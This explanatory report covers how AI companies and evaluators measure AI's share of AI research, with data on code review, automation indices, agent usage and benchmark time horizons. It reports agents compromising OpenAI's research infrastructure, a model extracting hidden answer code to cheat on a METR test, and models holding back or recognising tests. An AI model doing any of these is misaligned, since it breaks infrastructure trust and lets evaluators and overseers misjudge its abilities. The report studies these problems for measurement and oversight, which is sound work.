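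The record number of experiments also came during a summer when OpenAI was restricting some of its most advanced work, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On August 7 it placed further security restrictions on Astra, its newest model. Over the next week, computation for models of Astra's class fell by another 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers shifted computation to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A count of experiments treats a trial on an older model the same as one on the newest, so it could reach a record in the same month that controls were holding back frontier work.

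Grendel1209 reads OpenAI's newer charts as showing that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off by November, while researchers' use of coding agents had grown by about 900% since July. Some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If Grendel1209's reading is right, something other than the labour of setting up experiments was limiting their number. It could have been a shortage of chips, or of people to decide what to test and interpret the results. Either shortage would fit a one-time increase in the speed of research better than runaway acceleration. But agents might also have helped researchers run fewer, better experiments, in which case research would have progressed more than the number of experiments suggests.

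### Who still reads the code?

At Anthropic, the bottleneck has already moved from writing code to reviewing it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. On this evidence, it can help human reviewers but could not replace them.

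Some researchers have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are individual remarks, and no leading AI company publishes figures on how well its staff understand what AI produces.

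The best available numbers come from open-source projects, where review records are public. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before their methods could detect any AI-written changes, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. To treat all periods alike, they counted only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of a change being proposed.

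Bodkin and colleagues looked for traces of AI, such as labels that coding tools attach to their work, and found them in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. This is a minimum, since many tools leave no trace. Over the whole period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. They also set apart 42 "fleet" accounts, which had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They classed these accounts by volume alone, so some may use ordinary automation and no AI.

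| Merged changes | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed by another person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The fall in reviews for fleet accounts is the most dramatic figure, but it must be interpreted carefully. Across all three groups, the share of merged changes that nobody else had formally reviewed rose from about 24% to 32%, and nearly all of that increase came from the growing number of fleet changes. But the sample also gained many repositories over the period. Among the 332 that were active throughout, the unreviewed share fell slightly, from about 24% to 22%, so established projects had not abandoned formal review.

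Comments per thousand lines did fall by roughly half in these projects too, partly because changes got bigger. Across the full sample, the average reviewed change with no detected AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, a drop of only about a quarter. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to discuss.

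Bodkin and colleagues say the decline in comments suggests reduced attention, which seems fair. Comments fell by a similar amount on changes with and without detected AI. The second group may have included undetected AI code, reviewers may have had less time for everything, or some other habit may have changed. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, where engineers can discuss a change in person and leave no public comment.

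### A more informative figure

The share of merged code that no person has read would be a better signpost than the share that AI wrote. Two companies could both report that AI writes 95% of their code. If engineers at the first read all of it, the company can only move as fast as they can read. If engineers at the second read only half, the amount of unread code can grow as fast as AI can produce it, which removes one of the limits on automated research.

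A rise in the share of code that nobody reads would still need interpretation, because AI could be producing more routine files that don't need reading, or automated reviewers could have become better than people at finding faults. Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies should not accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding without strong evidence that it is safe. Even with such evidence, a regulator would want to know that people no longer set the pace of AI development.

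How closely people read code is harder to measure than whether AI wrote it. Pichai's figure would be the same whether Google's engineers studied the code they approved or just clicked a button. The open-source data point to the same problem, since formal reviews held up in established projects while comments per line fell. Bodkin and colleagues propose that companies could measure reading better by using their records of work with AI agents to track how often, and for how long, people inspect the output. They also propose audits in which engineers explain their work without AI help.

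Companies should report the figure separately for code that trains models or monitors their behaviour. An error in unread code for a billing page may cost a company some money, but one in training code can pass into the next model. It may be impossible to detect there, and fixing it can mean retraining the model.

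## How much of the research process do AI systems carry out?

Writing code is only one part of AI research. Researchers also have to choose a question, design and run an experiment, and work out what the result means. Judging how much of this process AI carries out requires a list of the tasks and a way to grade AI's part in each.

### A scale for research tasks

Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its descriptions are too broad to track AI research. One task it lists for computer scientists is finding solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training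 and tests, analysing the results, and communicating the findings.

Epoch divided each phase into smaller tasks. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware working and keeping models available to users. Epoch split a task whenever AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times. People disagree about tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to use a training method on a larger scale, so Epoch divided those especially finely.

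Epoch then gave each task an automation level from 0 to 5. The table summarises the levels, with an invented example of each for monitoring a training run.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the run and fixes every fault |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but does not change how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
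| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the overnight logs, and the engineer checks them and finds the fault |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction | The engineer tells AI to trace a fault, then to write a fix, and decides how to use it |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks AI to keep the run healthy and approves its repairs |
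| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI finds faults, repairs them and restarts the run while the engineer sleeps |

At level 3, a person still makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. At level 4, AI does most of that too, and the person checks and corrects its work.

Epoch calls its own grades "quite subjective". The list also describes research as people do it today, and AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like that. They may not need to write each other memos, for instance. Some tasks could then stay at level 0 even after AI had taken over most of the research.

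### How Anthropic calculates its index

Two leading companies adopted parts of Epoch's proposal within three months. OpenAI used the phases to sort what its agents do. Anthropic used the levels in its R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic assessed AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

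By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still closely directed AI on roughly two-thirds of the work (level 3), and AI only assisted or was absent on less than 10% (below level 3). None of the work was at level 5.

The final percentage depends on how much weight each category carries. If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of category *i*, with all the weights adding up to 1, the index is

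*I* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if AI leads that category and 0 if it does not. With equal weights, 26% of the 378 detailed categories would be about 98 of them. But a category can contain a task that someone does once a year or one that occupies a whole team.

No choice of weights is neutral. Weighting tasks by staff hours would hold the index down as AI improved. Suppose a task takes half of the staff's time, then AI takes the lead and people spend only a tenth as long supervising it. The task now makes up about 9% of staff hours, so the index would count it as 9% of the work instead of 50%. Counting every task equally would tend to push the index up, because agents make it easy to start many small jobs. A company could weight tasks by how long they would take people without AI, but it would then be counting work that nobody would have done by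 hand.

### How reliable is the 26%?

The most obvious weakness is that Claude grades its own role. A separate model acts as the judge, so the model that investigates a task doesn't approve its own answer. But two models from one company may share blind spots, so if the first overestimates what an agent did, the judge may accept the mistake.

The records could also mislead an impartial judge. Agents leave detailed logs, while a researcher who spots a flaw over lunch may leave no record of it, which would make AI's share of the work look too large. A researcher's confident summary of work that an agent did could make AI's share look too small, so the overall direction of the error is unclear.

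Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that same month for slower AI progress, partly because AI had begun to build its successors. A high figure supports his case. If legal duties were tied to the index, however, Anthropic would have a reason to prefer a low figure, as with code share.

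Outsiders could test the grades with fairly little work. Park says outside verification requires a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. People who did the work could also grade a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's grades. If they gave level 3 to most of the tasks Claude graded as level 4, the 26% figure would be much too high. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and plans to give independent evaluators access to monitor them.

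Even if every grade were correct, the index could exaggerate how suddenly AI's role had changed. A category counts for nothing at level 3 and in full at level 4, so a small improvement across many categories can produce a large jump. With so much of the work at level 3, another modest improvement could take the index past 50%. Anthropic could avoid this problem by reporting the share of work at every level each time. The task list also comes from July's records, so if Anthropic used the same list for February, the comparison leaves out any work that disappeared between the two months.

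METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews, supports the broad pattern but not the exact figure. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". This is consistent with Anthropic's finding of no work at level 5. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

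### Agent-workdays and spending

OpenAI has published measures of how much its researchers use agents. One is the agent-workday, which equals eight hours of agent running time. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the ratio was below one.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. It therefore does not mean that agents did three-quarters of the research. An agent that fails after six hours adds as much to the figure as one that succeeds after six hours. A faster agent can lower the figure, because it finishes the same job in less time.

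*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents worked six hours for every employee hour by August. This ratio looks higher than OpenAI's, but it covers the whole company, including sales and legal work, while OpenAI's covers only its research organisation. The difference therefore does not show that Anthropic had automated more of its research.

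Spending has grown quickly too. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. In its November report, OpenAI put the median at $2,400. This fourfold rise in about three months means ordinary researchers, not only a few enthusiasts, were using agents much more. It could also reflect a move to more expensive models, so it does not imply four times as much useful work.

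Usage remained very uneven in the summer. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000 a day in August, nearly twelve times the median. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people were comfortable managing many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. The companywide ratio is therefore a poor guide to a typical researcher's day. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

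Some of the clearest evidence that daily work has changed is that researchers stopped asking colleagues for help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where colleagues could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers apparently trusted agents enough to stop asking colleagues, and this evidence doesn't depend on an AI judge grading the agents' work.

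### How often agents succeed without help

What agents finish matters more than how long they run. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports a success rate of 79% for checking on training runs, whereas agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is running a finished model for users. One possible reason is that a training run produces regular measurements that show when something has gone wrong. Code that serves a model has to fit into a large existing system, and an agent may not discover a mistake until that system is under load.

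OpenAI also used an AI classifier to calculate the success rates in its September report. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the rates are more dependable for work with a clear result, such as getting a program to run, and less informative about open-ended research, where people may not know for months whether an idea was good.

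Over the six months before that report, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Under Anthropic's index, an agent can "lead" a task even if a person corrects it along the way, so the same work could count towards Anthropic's 26% but not towards OpenAI's 46%.

Researchers steer agents far more often than safety reviewers look at what the agents did. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents active at once on its most-used internal platform alone, according to Park. IT之家 reports that one automated system examined more than a billion agent actions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so highest-priority ones reached a human reviewer.

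### Why success rates can mislead

The success rate for delegated tasks depends partly on which tasks people choose to delegate. If agents complete 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 50%. If researchers learn to delegate four routine tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

The same effect can hide progress. Suppose the agents improve and now complete 90% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones, and researchers respond by delegating four hard tasks for every routine one. The overall completion rate falls to 42%, although the agents have become better at both kinds of work. A regulator who read that fall as a slowdown would be seriously mistaken.

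OpenAI's researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks to agents, which would tend to lower the success rate in the company's data. Between January and August, they also used agents much more to monitor training runs, where success is common, which would tend to raise the rate. Comparing only tasks of two to four hours reduces this distortion, but tasks of equal length can still differ greatly in difficulty.

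Even so, changes in what researchers delegated probably do not explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. In October, agents completed about 25% of tasks involving inference code, one of their weakest areas. If that rate holds for tasks of this length, October's agents would have slightly exceeded March's 23% even if every March task had involved inference code. Researchers were surely delegating some easier work in March, so the agents very likely improved.

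Companies could remove most of the doubt by reporting success rates by task type and length, and calculating the overall rate with the same mix of tasks every time. They could also test each new model on a fixed set of past tasks.

Neither change would show how much work researchers keep for themselves. If researchers delegated 30% of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents completed 46% of those unaided, agents would be doing only about 14% of such tasks without help. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their time, which would help a regulator see when researchers stop doing a kind of task themselves, even if agents' success rate has not changed.

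### Who chooses the direction of research?

AI's role in research still appears smallest in planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch's categories and found that every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

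The measure of planning is weak, however, because it counts tokens, and a decision takes very few. An agent might propose an experiment in 200 tokens and then write 100,000 tokens of code to run it. Planning would make up about 0.2% of its output, even though the agent chose the experiment.

Epoch's scale grades one task at a time, so a high automation level does not by itself show that AI is choosing the direction of research. AI can lead the repair of a training run while people make every decision about what to train. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the shift from "collaborates" to "leads" as one in which AI makes more consequential decisions, such as where to take research, but AI would be making that decision only if it reached a high level on the tasks in the "decide" phase.

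These tasks deserve close attention because each decision can commit weeks of work and a lot of scarce computation. While people make these decisions, their time also limits how fast the research can go.

AI may already be good enough to make some of these choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test that compared Claude's choices of the next research step with people's. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. However, picking the next step in an existing project is much easier than deciding which projects a company should fund.

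People could also hand over decisions without meaning to. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers there increasingly look for judgement over technical expertise, which suggests the company still wants people to make the important choices. But a busy researcher who receives twenty reasonable proposals from an agent may approve them all. The agent would then in effect have chosen the experiments, even though the records would show a person in charge.

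A company could check for this by recording who proposed each experiment, how often people rejected or substantially changed AI's proposals, and how much computation went to approved experiments. It should also report automation levels for the "decide" phase separately. If those tasks carried 5% of the weight in an index like Anthropic's, AI could take the lead on all of them and raise the total by only five percentage points.

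## How well do AI systems perform on tests of research work?

Data on real lab work depend on which jobs people choose to give AI. Tests avoid this problem because every model attempts the same tasks, often alongside human experts. A company can also run tests before it puts a model to work. But testers need tasks that are fairly short and easy to score, and much research takes a long time and is hard to score.

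### Comparing agents with experts

METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early attempt to compare AI agents directly with human experts. It has seven research-engineering tasks, such as repairing a damaged language model or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger one. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. When experts and agents both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours each, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. At the time, this suggested that agents worked fast but soon stopped making progress, a serious handicap in research projects that last for months.

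OpenAI released two similar tests. MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. PaperBench (2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 AI research papers from scratch. When the tests were released, the best agents earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the MLE-bench competitions and scored 21% on PaperBench.

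Models have since improved so much that those early results no longer reflect what current models can do. In a note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed four of the RE-Bench tasks in 86% to 100% of attempts. Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, had passed the same tasks in 0% to 50% of attempts. Companies often report such tests this way, counting an attempt as a pass if the model reaches a score that takes people a set number of hours. The results therefore don't show how far a model exceeded that score.

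In July 2026, METR still described agents as better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. It proposed measuring the budget at which the two perform equally well, called the expenditure horizon, and tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It then had agents try to beat a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make gains, but these disappeared when METR checked their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, but their expenditure horizon was at most about $3,000, and on larger budgets people would have achieved more for the same money.

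METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches soon strips them, so running it again gains little. If better agents outperformed people at every level of spending, there would be no expenditure horizon to measure. METR notes that if this held across frontier AI research, that research would be automated by many definitions.

### How METR computes a time horizon

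*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, converts test results into human working time. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. If METR has no reliable human times, it estimates the length.

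A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>].

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *β* sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, which is *h*(1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. If *β* is 0.6, it is only about 1.2 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in the length of task they can complete reliably.

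METR (2026) describes a model's horizon as the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the work takes people, not how long the model can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the model's success rate on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original task set. On tasks of roughly that length, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

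### The latest time horizons

METR originally found that the longest time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger task set, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the choice of tasks, because the new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which steepened the trend between them.

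| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The intervals for the newest models are wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test them. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, already called the set "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of it. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

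Even specialists had expected the tasks to remain difficult for AI longer. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used some much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

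Time horizon estimates can change in unexpected ways when a model is near the limit of a task set. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and falls to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public reduced the estimate to about 7 hours.

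The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for several kinds of error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months, which a legislature that needs years to respond can tolerate.

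However, increasing task length by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

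METR will also find it expensive to keep adding longer tasks. If the horizon grows from 40 hours to 400 in the next year, a person would need ten working weeks to complete one task of that length. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a rate of $119 an hour for its experts' time. At that rate, a single attempt would cost nearly $50,000.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures how efficiently a model reaches a result, and its tasks leave room for scores far above those of human experts. Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and draw the right conclusions. TasteVal gives the model the problem and tests the other two abilities. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that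 companies cannot train on them, but they published a similar one that is not in the test. In that task, the model must select the best 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages.

Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents to separate judgement from coding skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The tested model then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours in total.

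The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budgets. They could spend 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the expert baseline.

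They then calculated a compute multiplier for each model,

*m* = *C*<sub>expert</sub> / *C*<sub>model</sub>,

where each *C* is the computation needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computation and the model needed 20, *m* is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged this over six runs of each task and then over the tasks.

Opus 5.5 came first of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the best experts could be slight or very large. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computation, and a run by an expert cost $9,123. A company could therefore buy about 30 runs by the model for the price of one by an expert.

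The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert baseline, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So models are rapidly getting quicker at reaching results that good researchers could also reach, but their best results are improving much more slowly. The first trend matters more for the speed of research, and the second for whether AI can produce new kinds of results.

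An AI judge sorted 540 of the models' TasteVal submissions by novelty and found none with an invented component. The experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Good results on these tasks did not require invention, so TasteVal provides little evidence on whether models are less inventive than people.

The experts were better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at recognising when an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

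### Why choosing well matters more than coding fast

Suppose an experiment takes 2 hours to code and 18 hours to run. An agent that writes the code instantly shortens the cycle from 20 hours to 18, which makes research 11% faster. A researcher who chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many doubles the speed of research.

In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 fitted about three times as many training runs into the same computing budget when it did both jobs itself as when it worked through a separate coding agent. Its multiplier was almost the same, at 0.80 compared with 0.84 with the coding agent, so the extra runs did not make up for the lack of better ideas.

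The ability of models to choose experiments matters for the dispute over whether AI labour can replace scarce computation. Faster coding does little to relieve a shortage of chips, but choosing better experiments gets more out of every hour of chip time. If models keep improving at this, a fixed stock of chips would limit research less than many forecasts assume. Models may also be able to save computation by thinking longer. Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient when Jaffe and Sherburn made it reason more between experiments, although the confidence interval includes no gain.

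Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better taste alone can make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. The share of simulations in which this happened rose from 51% to 88%. They then added taste to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that AI progress was still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. With research fully automated, progress crossed the threshold for most of the plausible values of the returns to better researchers. If people still accounted for a third of research spending, progress crossed it for at most half of those values.

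Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. The calculations assume that the recent trend will continue, that it applies to work on thousands of chips as well as on one, and that models are improving as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments.

### Clean tests and messy work

All these tests give models a well-defined goal, and most give them a quick way to check their progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this helps by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, though with only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the scoring method, and might have lost as much efficiency without it. Both models lost between 50% and 60% of their efficiency, so messier work may lower scores without slowing the improvement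 from one model to the next.

The human times behind METR's horizons are often longer than a company's own staff would need, because the people METR hires are new to each task, much like freelancers, while staff already know the code. An experienced insider might finish one of METR's week-long tasks in much less than a week. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Consistent with this, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

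Models are weakest on tests of judgement with no checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models are improving on these tests too. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar".

Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Other researchers agree with those preferences only about 77% of the time, and random guessing would match them 50% of the time, which leaves a narrow range of scores for telling a good model from an excellent one.

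Political science shows a similar gap between designing a study and choosing what to study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Choosing which questions to study could be one of the last parts of AI research that companies automate, and it has the least reliable tests. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Regulators may therefore have very little trend data on the work that still depends on people, even though they have good data on work that AI already does well.

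### Models that cheat or hold back

A score also depends on whether a model does the task as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. At the recent rate of progress, models would take more than 16 months to go from a time horizon of 11 hours to one of 270 hours.

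Better test design can reduce cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks and instructions to discourage it, and found none in the newest models' official submissions.

Cheating makes a model look better than it is, and testers can often find it by examining the work. A model that holds back is harder to detect, because a failure from lack of effort can look just like a failure from lack of ability. Suppose, for example, that a model completes 20% of a set of coding tasks when testers present them as research on AI capabilities, but only 12% when they present the same tasks as safety research.

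A tester who used only the safety version would underestimate this model's performance by 40%, and might also mistake progress for decline. If an earlier model had completed 15% of the tasks under both descriptions, the tester would see scores fall from 15% to 12%, even though the share of tasks the models could complete had risen from 15% to at least 20%.

Open refusals cause less trouble because testers can see them. When Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn could treat the result as missing.

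A model may also behave differently when it recognises it is being tested. Transformer, an AI newsletter, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this weakened its own results.

Testers could look for underperformance by presenting the same task in several ways and comparing the scores. The highest score the model gets without cheating is a minimum estimate of what it can do. A regulator who treats a low score as a reason to wait should ask whether anyone has made that comparison.

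## Can researchers' reports of higher productivity be trusted?

People who do AI research see the messy work that tests leave out, so AI companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. To give such a figure, people have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and their estimates can be badly wrong.

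### The 2025 trial

The best evidence on this question comes from a METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, they could not look more productive just by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

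The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, for $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial estimated the change in completion time,

*S* = *T*<sub>AI</sub> / *T*<sub>no AI</sub> − 1,

where each *T* is the average time under one condition. The result was +19%, so AI made the developers slower. The confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%.

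Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, work that would have taken ten hours without AI took 11.9 hours with it, whereas a 20% cut would have brought it down to eight. Outside experts were wrong too, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers recorded their own times, so they probably knew roughly how long each job had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI.

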